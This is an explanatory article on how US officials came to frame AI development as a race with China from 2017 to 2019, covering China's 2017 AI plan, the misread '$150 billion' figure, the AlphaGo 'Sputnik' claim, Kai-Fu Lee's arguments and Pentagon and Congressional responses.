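# How Washington came to see AI as a race with China, 2017 to 2019

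## What did China's 2017 AI plan say, and how was it read in Washington?

On 20 July 2017, China's State Council, its cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan). American fears of losing an artificial intelligence (AI) race with China emerged that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, and the plan did much to set them off. Between 2017 and 2019, many officials, legislators, executives and analysts in Washington adopted this race framing, in which AI development is a contest that one country will win and the other lose.

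AI had by then advanced quickly for about five years. Batson (2018) explains in *Seizing the moment for artificial intelligence* that most of what the media call AI is machine learning, particularly a branch called deep learning. To build a deep-learning system that recognizes faces, a developer runs many examples through layers of simple calculations, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers in those layers until the output matches the right answers. The developer does not write out rules for recognizing a face. From 2012, such systems overtook older methods at recognizing images, and then at speech and translation. In 2016 one of them, Google's AlphaGo, beat a South Korean master at the board game Go, which resonated particularly in China.

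The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, covering general policy, research strategy, and automation and the economy. All three concluded that machine learning was enabling a revolution in AI that would transform both the economy and national security, according to *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an op-ed by Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania listed under the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Representative Daniel Lipinski listed the research strategy's seven priorities in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the record of a hearing of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology: long-term investment, collaboration between people and AI, ethical and legal questions, safety and security, public datasets, standards, and the workforce.

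Some American officials already associated autonomy with China before Beijing published its plan, because of the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, which dates from 2014. The strategy aimed to make up for the growing strength of Chinese and Russian forces with new technology, notably autonomous machines. (Nuclear weapons had been the first offset, meant to counter the Soviet Union's larger forces, and precision-guided weapons the second.) Donald Trump took office in January 2017, and by that summer his administration was trying to cut science spending and had no AI strategy of its own.

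### The text

DigiChina published its English *Full Translation* (2017) on 1 August, twelve days after the original appeared. The plan has three steps, each with targets for industry size.

| By | Overall aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | over 150 billion RMB | over 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies world-leading | over 400 billion RMB | over 5 trillion RMB |
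| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation center | over 1 trillion RMB | over 10 trillion RMB |

The core AI industry consists of firms whose main business is AI. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018) notes that the line between it and the related industries is fuzzy, and reads the figures as gross output, the value of what the firms would produce. A month after the plan's release, Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in *Beijing's AI Strategy* that the existing industry was worth around 10 billion RMB, which makes the 2030 target a hundredfold increase. Ding used a market-research estimate and calculated that the 2020 target alone meant growing tenfold in three years.

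The plan states bluntly that AI "has become a new focus of international competition", that the major developed countries are trying to seize the initiative, and that China needs a "first-mover advantage". American readers who saw it as competitive therefore had grounds in the text. But the plan never names the United States, and other passages invite foreign companies to open research centers in China, encourage Chinese firms to work with leading foreign universities, and commend open-source sharing.

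Defense is one of the plan's six "focus tasks". It takes up a single paragraph, on military-civil fusion (translated as "military-civilian integration"), the Chinese policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. The paragraph lists uses for AI that include command and decision-making, war-gaming and equipment. National defense also comes up in the goals for 2025 and 2030 and in the passages on research platforms, so the length of this paragraph is a poor measure of Beijing's interest.

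The plan discusses Chinese society at greater length. It says AI will "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable, and it calls for video analysis and biometric identification for the police. For the aging population, the same chapter proposes wearable health monitors and "intelligent elder care communities". It also proposes smart courts, and the plan elsewhere proposes smart fisheries.

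The plan gives more space to safety than the headlines would suggest. It lists job losses, violations of privacy and challenges to international norms among the dangers of AI. It calls for AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable", with initial ethical norms by 2020 and, by 2025, initial laws and the ability to assess AI security. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so it is not always clear which one the plan means.

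The plan also acknowledges weaknesses. According to the plan, China ranked second in the world in papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition, but it lacked "major original results" in basic theory and core algorithms, lagged in high-end chips, and had a supply of top talent "far from meeting demand". The plan contains no budget. Its chapter on resources describes a mix of state funds, venture capital and other private money, with the market in the dominant role, but gives no total.

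### What kind of document it was

Along with the text, the translators published an interpretation in three signed parts, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). The first part, by Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, deals most directly with how much weight to give the plan. Creemers argued that it was "not a moonshot", because the Apollo program had one simple objective, to send someone to the Moon and bring him back. He thought the 2017 plan was more like a list for Santa, with little about how to obtain the items other than by throwing money at them. He also wrote that the drafters had included some phrases only to soothe agencies whose consent they needed. Still, he did not think foreigners could ignore the plan, since leaders spend political capital on such a text and considerable resources would follow. But he rejected the idea that it was a ploy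 for world domination, because Chinese planners were looking mainly at problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an aging country.

In the second part, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster argued that the plan served the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and could stay relevant by tying AI to nearly every other science program. The plan placed the office in charge of implementation inside that ministry. Laskai also thought the arrangement served the ministry, and that it might do harm because it added a layer of bureaucracy and the ministry's leaders had a record of meddling in research for short-term political ends. Triolo and Webster doubted that government planners would lead in practice anyway, because private companies held the data and could pay for the talent.

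Matt Sheehan's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018) gives the best explanation of how a wish list could have practical effects. Sheehan contrasted AI with China's high-speed railways, which central officials planned and state-owned firms largely built, at a cost of around $360 billion over a decade. The AI plan also sets an ambitious central goal, but it works quite differently. Its strategic objectives, which foreigners studied most closely, fill 530 words in English. The focus tasks run to 6,704 words and name hundreds of desired applications, down to smart parcel sorting. Sheehan took these as suggestions to mayors and provincial governors, whose promotion depends on impressing their superiors. A local official picks an item and supports it with a subsidy, a purchasing contract or a demonstration project. One development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (about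 $1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund.

Sheehan thought Creemers had described the list correctly but underrated its effect. He expected waste, probably tens of billions of dollars. He made exceptions for chips and military projects, which Beijing did direct from the top. He also thought the method suited the economic goals much better than the scientific ones, since local subsidies can spread a proven technology but cannot be relied on to produce a breakthrough.

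Much of China's AI activity was under way before the plan came out in July 2017. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily well before the government set targets. Ding lists several earlier official plans, and the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council issued its plan. The plan is therefore good evidence of what China's leaders wanted officials to care about, but much weaker evidence of what the state would spend or what Chinese laboratories could do.

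### The first American readings

Within days of the plan's release, Axios published *China declares AI war with U.S.*, which reported that China would catch up with the United States in AI research by 2020. The plan's own goal for that year was to reach "globally advanced levels", and it named no country. The article acknowledged that comprehensive numbers did not exist but inferred that China meant to spend "much, much more" on AI research than the United States. For comparison, it cited one of the Obama reports, which had counted about $1 billion a year of unclassified federal investment in 2015 and 2016, and it noted that the Trump administration wanted to cut science spending. The worry was therefore partly about U.S. policy from the start, because Washington seemed to be easing off just as China announced its push.

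Others compared the situation to the space race. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, which Transformer recalls, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the country was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". By February 2018, MacroPolo reported, high-ranking military leaders and AI entrepreneurs were citing the plan as evidence that the United States was falling behind.

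Elsa Kania, who had helped translate the plan, made a more careful case for concern in *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan* (2017). She started from military-civil fusion. If Beijing intends civilian advances to be ready for military use, she argued, an ordinary investment or research partnership may eventually strengthen the Chinese armed forces. She cited Neurala, a Boston start-up whose software grew out of work for the US Air Force and NASA, and which had taken money from a Chinese investor in 2016. She granted that the American military was pursuing AI too, but thought the Chinese state's relationship with its companies was fundamentally different. She wanted stronger review of foreign investment and more funding and talent at home, but warned that a clumsy response could drive investment away from American start-ups.

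The argument depends on how well fusion works in practice, but the plan shows only that Beijing wanted it. In her part of the commentary by Creemers and colleagues, Kania wrote that repurposing breakthroughs between civilian and military settings would "not necessarily be straightforward".

In September, Kania and Gregory Allen charged in the title of a CNAS op-ed that China was using America's own plan. The texts give this some support, since each of the seven priorities in the 2016 research strategy has a counterpart in the Chinese document, including less obvious ones such as public datasets and collaboration between people and machines. Ding also found evidence that Chinese planners used American strategy as a reference point. But the resemblance does not prove copying, because almost any government that asked its scientists for an AI strategy would get standards, training and long-term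 research. A Chinese three-year AI plan of May 2016 also came before the Obama reports, and the 2017 plan's industry targets and signals to local officials have no American model. The charge was still useful for criticizing Washington, which had written a strategy and, on this view, left a rival to carry it out.

### The $150 billion

The plan set a 2030 output target of 1 trillion RMB for the core AI industry, about $150 billion at the exchange rate of the time. In Washington, the figure came to be read as government spending. But firms earn most of their output by selling to customers, so meeting the target would not necessarily require heavy government spending, or follow from it.

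Early reports began to confuse the size of the AI industry China planned to build with the amount it would invest. Data Center Dynamics' *China announces major AI plans, hopes to become world leader by 2030* correctly described a domestic industry worth nearly $150 billion, and cited a *New York Times* report of a separate "multibillion-dollar" state investment initiative. Pachal (2017), in *China thinks it can build better AI than Google*, told Mashable readers that China was "willing to bet $150 billion", and in the next sentence that it would create an industry of that size.

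The error also appeared in think tank publications. West and Allen (2018), in the Brookings Institution report *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world*, attributed China's rapid progress to "a national goal of investing $150 billion in AI". (This Allen is John Allen, a retired Marine general.) The report's discussion of national security correctly gives the figure as the value of a domestic industry. Eleven months later, Brookings' write-up of a panel discussion, *How the U.S. and China can compete and cooperate on artificial intelligence*, repeated the claim that China was committed to investing $150 billion. Lamar Smith, who chaired the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, told the June 2018 hearing that by some accounts China was investing $7 billion through 2030, about one-twentieth of the investment figure also circulating in Washington that spring and summer.

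Beijing has never published a total for its AI spending, as The Star's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought* (2019) noted. In December 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, tried to estimate the part that went to public research and development (R&D) in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019). Acharya and Arnold started with the Chinese finance ministry's accounts for 2018 and estimated AI's share of public R&D. For basic research, they searched the grants of China's main science foundation for AI terms. For applied research, they reviewed 594 sub-projects in government funding calls and counted 22 as AI on a strict test and 85 on a generous one. They then applied these shares to the whole budget. China does not disclose its military research budget, so they assumed that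 all the science spending the ministry had left unexplained might be military, that about 60 percent of it was R&D, and that AI's share of that R&D was similar to the civilian share.

| Public R&D, 2018 | Budget examined | Assumed AI share | AI R&D | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 billion RMB | 1–3% | $0.09–0.29 billion | low to moderate |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 billion RMB | 3–10% | $1.6–5.4 billion | low |
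| Defense | up to 185 billion RMB | 1–10% | $0.3–2.7 billion | very low |
| Total | | | $2.0–8.4 billion | very low |

Acharya and Arnold offered these numbers only as an order of magnitude, a few billion dollars and at most close to ten. They were more confident that the Chinese government was not spending tens of billions a year on AI R&D. The US government planned spending of the same order for fiscal year 2020, with nearly $1 billion for civilian agencies and $4 billion for the Defense Department.

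Spread evenly over the thirteen years to 2030, an investment of $150 billion would come to about $11.5 billion a year, which is above the top of the CSET range, but not far above it. The misreading is most misleading when someone compares the full sum with a single year of American spending, because China then appears to outspend the United States many times over.

The estimate also leaves out state money that reached AI companies through Chinese "guidance funds," which are state-backed venture funds. Acharya and Arnold allowed that, on very generous assumptions, these funds might have put between $2 billion and $8 billion into AI companies in 2018, but did not count this as research spending. The funds often raise far less than they announce, and they pay out over as long as ten years.

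A second group of analysts doubted that anyone could estimate the total. In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, a 2020 study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, Colvin, Liu and colleagues applied the US government's definition of AI research to civilian Chinese programs and found only $138 million for 2018 that was potentially comparable with American figures. They called this a lower bound. The two programs with adequate data covered only about a tenth of China's civilian public R&D, and the researchers judged that extending the result to the rest would not be credible. Their findings suggest that the CSET range is a reasoned guess, useful mainly for ruling out the largest claims.

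Its estimate of military spending is the least certain, and later research by the same center suggested a higher figure. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese military may have edge over US artificial intelligence* reported that the center's researchers examined more than 18,300 People's Liberation Army contracts and concluded that the Chinese military could be spending as much on AI as the US military, or even more.

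## Was AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", and what did Kai-Fu Lee argue?

The AlphaGo matches gave Washington a simple explanation for China's 2017 plan. AlphaGo is a Go program from DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014. In Go, two players place stones on a board and try to surround territory. The board allows more positions than there are atoms in the known universe, so no computer can examine them all. As late as 2014, people expected it to take another decade for a machine to beat the best humans. In March 2016, in Seoul, AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player then ranked the best in the world, in three straight games. Axios reported that China blocked live coverage of his defeat.

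A "Sputnik moment" is a rival's technical feat that shocks a country into a national effort. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, and the United States responded by creating NASA, paying for more science education and eventually landing on the Moon. People who call AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment mean that a Western feat shocked China into a similar effort.

### Where the claim came from

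The *New York Times* made the comparison in July 2017, when it reported on the plan. It had spoken to two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. Quartz reported that month that, by their account, the defeats at Go had "played a role" in the plan's ambitions. By 3 August the claim was stronger. The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI superpower* (2017) cited the same professors for the view that the games had "galvanized" Chinese politicians to invest in AI, and added that the pair had helped to shape the plan. If so, they were in a position to know what officials were thinking, but it is hard to tell from these accounts how they ranked AlphaGo among the government's reasons.

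Gregory Allen, co-author of the op-ed about "America's own plan", took up the claim in December 2017 in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. Sputnik frightened Americans, he explained, because it showed them that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. He thought AlphaGo had taught China the same two lessons about AI. He mentioned only the match against Lee Sedol, and his new evidence was that many leading Chinese computer scientists had attended in person. Allen was criticizing the proposed American budget, which would cut the National Science Foundation's spending on AI by 10 percent. He argued that China had already had its shock, and that if the United States waited for its own, it would probably be too late.

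The best-known version of the Sputnik comparison is in Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018). Lee is a computer scientist who ran Google's business in China before becoming a venture capitalist in Beijing. He opened with Ke Jie's defeat and said that AlphaGo's victories, taken together, became China's Sputnik moment, but he dated the country's "artificial intelligence fever" to the 2016 match, which he said had drawn more than 280 million Chinese viewers. Lee was a good witness to the mood among investors and company founders, and he admitted that the buzz "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik.

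In 2020, Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, wrote in the Belfer Center's *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?* that China's AI drive began with President Xi Jinping's "personal reaction" to the defeat of the Go champion. In their account, Xi declared that China had to lead in the technology and set the targets himself. They credited Kai-Fu Lee's book and gave no other source for Xi's reaction. But the passage on the matches that Asia Society published from the book attributes the plan to "the Chinese central government" and does not mention Xi. Lee was also an unlikely source for Xi's private reactions. When a member at the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order* in October 2018 asked whether he discussed the repressive uses of AI with Chinese officials, he replied that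 "no government consults me on anything". Allison and Schmidt also confused the two matches, dating Lee Sedol's defeat to 2016 in one passage and to 2017 in another.

### Did AlphaGo cause the plan?

AlphaGo made an impression in China. In March 2016, Fortune (2016) reported on a Chinese forum about the "AlphaGo War between Man and Machine" and Chinese AI. Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese military writing on AI, found that Lee Sedol's defeat had prompted high-level military seminars and symposiums. One military commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy. Kania concluded that the match had deeply informed the military's thinking about AI. Kania's findings are the best documentary support for the Sputnik claim, but they are weaker evidence of what motivated the State Council.

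Ke Jie's defeat came too late to explain much about China's AI plan. The State Council released the plan less than two months later, very little time for a document that needed the consent of so many agencies. Premier Li Keqiang had already included AI in the government's annual work report for the first time that spring, and in March China had opened a national deep-learning laboratory under the search company Baidu. A Wilson Center (2017) brief written in June, before the plan came out, described "high-level policies with ambitious and quantifiable targets" for AI.

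Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 is a better candidate for a "Sputnik moment", but Chinese policy was moving before that too. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan of May 2015, covered robotics and intelligent manufacturing and set a target for autonomous vehicles. Baidu's chief executive began promoting a national "China Brain" project the same year, and Kania thought later government plans might partly reflect his lobbying. The government's three-year "Internet Plus" plan for AI followed in May 2016, two months after the match. AlphaGo could have influenced it, but officials had probably begun work on it earlier. In August 2016 a five-year science plan called for progress in AI, and the science ministry later added a large research program called "AI 2.0".

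Foreign governments gave China another reason to act. The plan's opening, as quoted in Gregory Allen's 2019 report for the Center for a New American Security, says the major developed countries were treating AI as a "major strategy" for competitiveness and national security. The Obama reports had come out only about nine months before the plan. The 2016 match probably gave urgency and a large audience to a policy that already had backers. The evidence for Xi's personal reaction is too weak to rely on.

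### Lee's argument

Lee had a long history with game-playing programs. In 1986, as a doctoral student, he wrote the first one to beat a member of the world championship team at Othello, a simpler relative of Go. But the Go matches were only the opening scene of his book. Its case about China and the United States runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which companies apply what researchers already know.
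2. In such an age, data matters more than elite scientists.
3. China has more data than the United States.
4. China also has tougher entrepreneurs, plenty of competent engineers and a supportive state.
5. Therefore China "will soon match or even overtake" the United States in developing and deploying AI.

Lee's argument depends mostly on his claim about implementation. He held that AI had produced one real breakthrough in about sixty years, deep learning, and compared it to electricity, which led to countless applications without any need for an "electricity 2.0". At the Council on Foreign Relations he conceded that this premise "may very well be wrong", and that if another breakthrough came, the United States would probably lead again. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding rejected the idea of a single breakthrough in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, the main critical review of the book, published in *Foreign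 Affairs* in November 2018. They pointed out that researchers had laid the foundations of deep learning decades earlier and had since improved it through many small and medium-sized innovations, which were continuing. If so, laboratories that do fundamental research would stay ahead in ways that profit-seeking companies could not.

Lee accepted that the United States had about ten times as many "super experts", of whom he thought there were perhaps a thousand. But he argued that China had more competent engineers, the next level down, and that they were enough to build products. The available counts do not show whether he was right about the engineers. Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* cited a Chinese report that counted about 18,200 AI workers in China and 29,000 in the United States at the end of 2017, and ranked China only sixth in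 top researchers. Kania cited LinkedIn figures of 50,000 for China and 850,000 for the United States, though LinkedIn probably missed many engineers in China. Both sources put the United States ahead, but their figures differ so much that they cannot be counting the same kind of worker.

Lee roughly estimated that a Chinese company might have three to four times as many users as an American one and learn three to four times as much about each, because people in China used their phones to pay for meals, rent bicycles and file taxes. He multiplied these figures to get about ten times the data. Lee and Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group had made a similar case in a December 2017 white paper. According to GZERO Media (2017), they reported that China had three times as many mobile phone users as the United States, ten times as many online food orders and fifty times the volume of mobile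 payments.

Zwetsloot and colleagues did not dispute that China had more data, but they questioned how useful it was. Lee called China the "Saudi Arabia of data", but data, unlike oil, is mostly useful for questions about the thing it records. Records of what Chinese readers click on help a company choose news for them, but are unlikely to help an army. Companies can also struggle to use the data they have. Insiders at Tencent, which owns WeChat, said it had trouble combining data from its own departments.

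Lee's book said that American internet companies had failed in China because the market was too unusual for outsiders. The economist Preston McAfee, who had worked for Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, replied in *Review of AI Superpowers* that if this was true, data from that market would be "next to useless" for services elsewhere. He also noted that Visa handled transactions on a similar scale to WeChat's payment service. These are strong objections to Lee's larger claim about world leadership, but they do much less to weaken his claim that Chinese companies would do well in China.

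Lee called China's entrepreneurs gladiators. They had started by copying American websites, and those who survived the ruthless competition had learned to build businesses that rivals could not easily copy. His example was Dianping, which began as a restaurant review site and later built its own payment platform and a force of delivery riders on scooters. Yelp, its American counterpart, tried delivery using mostly the restaurants' own infrastructure, then retreated to reviews. Lee also described fraud and dirty tricks, which McAfee thought he implicitly admired. McAfee thought this sort of competition was more likely to produce another Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal.

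Lee described the Chinese state's role more cautiously than many of his American readers did. He told his audience in New York that Chinese policies set a tone and were not "a huge funding source of a trillion dollars". As far as he knew, the State Council had attached no money to the 2017 plan, but he said the plan had made banks more willing to buy AI software. This agrees with Sheehan's account and differs greatly from others' reports of a $150 billion investment. Lee gave most credit to local governments, which were building research parks and roads designed for driverless cars.

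Zwetsloot and colleagues still found him too generous about state-led projects. They pointed out that China's semiconductor fund, which Allen and Kania had cited as a $150 billion success, had invested only $12 billion since 2014. South Korea's Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

Lee did not expect China to lead in everything. He divided AI into four overlapping waves, which he also set out in an essay for Fortune (2018):

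- Internet AI learns from clicks and purchases, and chooses what to show each user. Lee's argument about data applies most directly here.
- Business AI learns from company records, for example to detect credit card fraud or decide on loans. Lee gave the United States a decisive advantage in many of these uses, because American companies kept more standardized data.
- Perception AI can see and hear, as in face recognition and voice assistants. Lee said in October 2018 that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, computer vision and face recognition were all Chinese.
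- Autonomous AI can move and handle things, as in driverless cars and fruit-picking robots. Lee thought American firms had a sizeable lead in driverless cars.

### An investor's case, and a warning about races

Lee had a financial stake in Chinese AI. A profile on the website of his firm, Sinovation Ventures, describes him as one of the leading investors in Chinese AI start-ups, with 300 companies and a $1.8 billion fund. He openly told the Council that the firm invested "basically" only in China, that AI was its largest area, and that his companies had sold much more after the 2017 plan came out. The belief that China would take the lead was good for his business, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

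Lee's most quoted statistic is that Chinese venture-capital investors provided 48 percent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, passing the United States for the first time. He presented this as a response to the call in the Chinese government's AI plan, but more than half the year had passed before the plan came out. The figure also leaves out what large companies such as Google spent on their own research.

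Lee rejected the conclusion that many readers drew from his book. In the final chapter he warned that talk of an AI race could lead to zero-sum thinking, and compared international competition in AI to the early export of steam engines and lightbulbs. He argued in New York that the Chinese and American technology industries were "parallel" universes, so a Chinese investor could back a Chinese company that sells to Chinese customers without any American company having to lose. He worried most about unemployment, and predicted that within a couple of decades AI would be capable of doing 40 to 50 percent of American jobs.

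The idea of parallel universes describes consumer apps well, but it is only partly convincing because the two countries shared money, laboratories and people. Between 2012 and mid-2017, according to Kania, investors based in China took part in 641 technology deals in the United States, worth $19 billion. Baidu had a laboratory in Silicon Valley and Tencent had announced one in Seattle. These ties strengthen Lee's case that both sides could gain, but they also alarmed American officials worried about military-civil fusion. Lee was less optimistic about other countries, which he expected to be left to "pick up the scraps".

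His warning had little effect on how people received the book. *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (Chandler, 2018), published in Fortune, summarized it as a forecast that China would overtake the United States within a decade and that smaller countries would have to side with one or the other. *The Economist* ran the headline "In the struggle for AI supremacy, China will prevail". IEEE Spectrum called the book "something of a bait and switch" because its first half presented a battle between two countries. Eurasia Group had marketed the earlier white paper similarly, placing it in "the most important technology race of the 21st century".

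Zwetsloot and colleagues agreed with Lee's warning, and added that a Cold War mindset could push governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early. But they thought the warning was "too little, too late" in a book with such a title, and that Lee had contributed to the thinking he opposed by overstating China's strengths.

### The forecast in 2026

On Chandler's reading, Lee's forecast has until 2028 to come true. At the end of 2026, American companies make the strongest publicly available models. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind the American ones. China has therefore nearly matched the United States, as Lee expected when many Americans did not, but has not moved ahead.

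His reasoning has held up less well than his forecast. He was right that nothing would soon replace deep learning, which today's leading models still use. But researchers kept finding better ways to build and train these systems, much as his *Foreign Affairs* critics had expected. The models also learn largely from text that companies in either country can collect, and China's records of payments and takeout orders add little to that.

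Computing power turned out to matter far more than Lee expected. He thought that once a country had enough of it, the quantity of data would decide the outcome. In January 2026, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that computing power was now the most significant American advantage. He wrote that American companies controlled roughly 70 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and Chinese companies about 10 percent, which let the Americans train larger models and serve more customers. Kahl still thought that neither country could achieve true dominance.

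Lee's judgment about business AI has held up better. VentureBeat reported that he more recently told an audience the United States would "clearly" lead in getting companies to adopt AI, because Chinese firms were not used to paying for software subscriptions. He also thought America was losing to China in AI hardware, which is hard to reconcile with Kahl's figures on chips.

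## What did the Pentagon, Congress and the White House do?

The United States had started on several of its main measures before China published its AI plan in July 2017. Accounts of the period tend to obscure this by starting with China's plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), an overview for members of Congress, opens with the plan, then moves to Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI would rule the world, and only then to American strategy.

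| Measure | Date | Origin | Mention of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | 26 April 2017 | Before the plan | None |
| National Defense Strategy (public summary) | 19 January 2018 | Congress required it in December 2016 | Yes, alongside Russia |
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | 27 June 2018 | Advisers proposed such a body in October 2016 | Not in its stated aims |
| Foreign-investment law | 13 August 2018 | Senate staff work from autumn 2016 | In a reporting duty |
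| Export-control law | 13 August 2018 | After the plan | Not in its section on emerging technologies |
| NSCAI | 13 August 2018 | After the plan | Not in its mandate |
| American AI Initiative | 11 February 2019 | After the plan | None |
| Pentagon AI strategy (public summary) | 12 February 2019 | After the plan; classified version June 2018 | Yes, alongside Russia |

### The Pentagon

The Pentagon started Project Maven because American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, set it up with a short memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). He told the team to organize the labeling of sample footage, develop or buy algorithms that could detect objects in it, find the computing power, and add the resulting software to existing military systems in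 90-day sprints. The military would first use it in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). According to the Department of Defense, the initial software was designed to detect 38 classes of objects.

Work justified Project Maven by the need to keep ahead of "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but did not name them. He had promoted the Third Offset strategy, so he probably had China and Russia partly in mind. But his memo came three months before China's 2017 AI plan, so it was not a response to it. China became part of the argument over Maven a year later, when Google's employees objected to the company's involvement and Google decided to withdraw. Work, by then out of office, pointed out that Google was working on AI with parts of the Chinese government.

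The Department of Defense made a much larger change in January 2018, when Defense Secretary James Mattis released its *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018). Competition between states replaced terrorism as the main concern of American security policy. The summary calls China a "strategic competitor" that seeks to dominate the Indo-Pacific and eventually to displace the United States as the leading power. AI has a modest place in the document, appearing with hypersonics and biotechnology in a list of new technologies and again under the seventh of eight areas for modernization, where the department promises to "invest broadly" in its military uses. The case against China rests on other things, such as its conduct in the South China Sea and its pressure on neighboring economies. Still, once the Pentagon had made China a priority, officials could easily treat any important technology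 as part of the contest.

Mattis wrote to Trump that the United States was not keeping pace with China and asked for a national AI strategy comparable to the Chinese one, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* (2018), which relayed a *New York Times* report. He also wanted a presidential commission to inspire an effort by the whole country. MeriTalk's *Mattis Urged AI Strategy Earlier This Year, Report Says* dates the memo to May 2018, shortly after the White House announced its own AI committee. The memo is the best evidence that China's plan directly influenced the Pentagon's leadership, although this evidence depends on a newspaper's account of it.

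On 27 June 2018 Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor, ordered the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. As Covington (2018), a law firm, described his memo, the center had four tasks:

- run large projects on urgent problems that several parts of the military shared;
- build a common stock of data, tools and expertise;
- work with companies, universities and other partners;
- help to develop standards and rules for military AI.

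The armed services had to coordinate any AI project costing more than $15 million a year with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which would also take over Maven. Futurism reported a cost estimate of $1.7 billion and said the Pentagon already had about 600 AI projects. An analyst told Breaking Defense (*Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO*, 2018) that the military did not keep all the data it collected and often stored it in formats that machine-learning systems could not easily use.

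Work told the same outlet that he welcomed the center as an early answer, mainly to China's plans for AI and partly to Russia's. He also complained that it had taken too long, since the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers, had recommended something similar much earlier. GovAI's *JAIC* dates that recommendation to October 2016, nine months before the Chinese plan, so the plan cannot have been the source of the idea, though it may have helped the idea win approval.

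In the introduction to the public summary of its AI strategy, the Pentagon warned that military AI investments by other nations, "particularly China and Russia", threatened to erode American advantages and destabilize the international order. It published the summary the day after Trump's executive order on AI. Shanahan had approved a classified version in June 2018, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). Much of the rest of the document concerns routine matters, such as predicting when parts will fail, managing supplies and training staff. The department also offered to share its ethical guidelines and safety procedures to encourage other nations to use AI responsibly.

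Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) reported that the Pentagon had cast Chinese development of intelligent weapons as an existential threat to the international order. It left out Russia, which the Pentagon's summary mentions alongside China. As an example of the summary's stark language, Axios quoted a warning that failing to adopt AI would lead to obsolete systems, weaker alliances, and lost markets and prosperity. The Pentagon had taken most of that passage, almost word for word, from the previous year's defense strategy, where it warned of American decline if the department failed to meet its objectives in general.

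### Congress

Congress acted most forcefully on Chinese investment. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can review foreign purchases of American companies on security grounds. Until 2018 it could generally do so only when the buyer would gain control, so it could not review a Chinese fund's purchase of a small stake in a start-up, even if the fund also got a seat on the board.

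In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Hanke (2021) recalled that Senator John Cornyn of Texas assigned him in the fall of 2016 to look for such gaps. In June 2017, Kania's *Beyond CFIUS* described a bill that Cornyn was reportedly drafting to tighten scrutiny of Chinese investment in AI and other sensitive technologies. *U.S. May Restrict Chinese Investment in Silicon Valley AI* (2017), a Reuters report carried by Fortune, described an unreleased Pentagon study with a similar message. Both articles appeared about a month before the State Council issued its plan.

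The unreleased study was probably an early version of *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (Brown and Singh, 2018), which the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), the Pentagon's office for dealing with technology companies, published in January 2018. Brown and Singh found that Chinese investors had taken part in 10 to 16 percent of all American venture deals between 2015 and 2017, up from an average of 6 percent for 2010 to 2015. AI came first in their list of the technologies involved. They argued that the United States had kept its military lead by being first with new technology, and that it could lose this lead if China gained access to the same start-ups at the same time. They also noted that the government neither monitored nor restricted venture investment.

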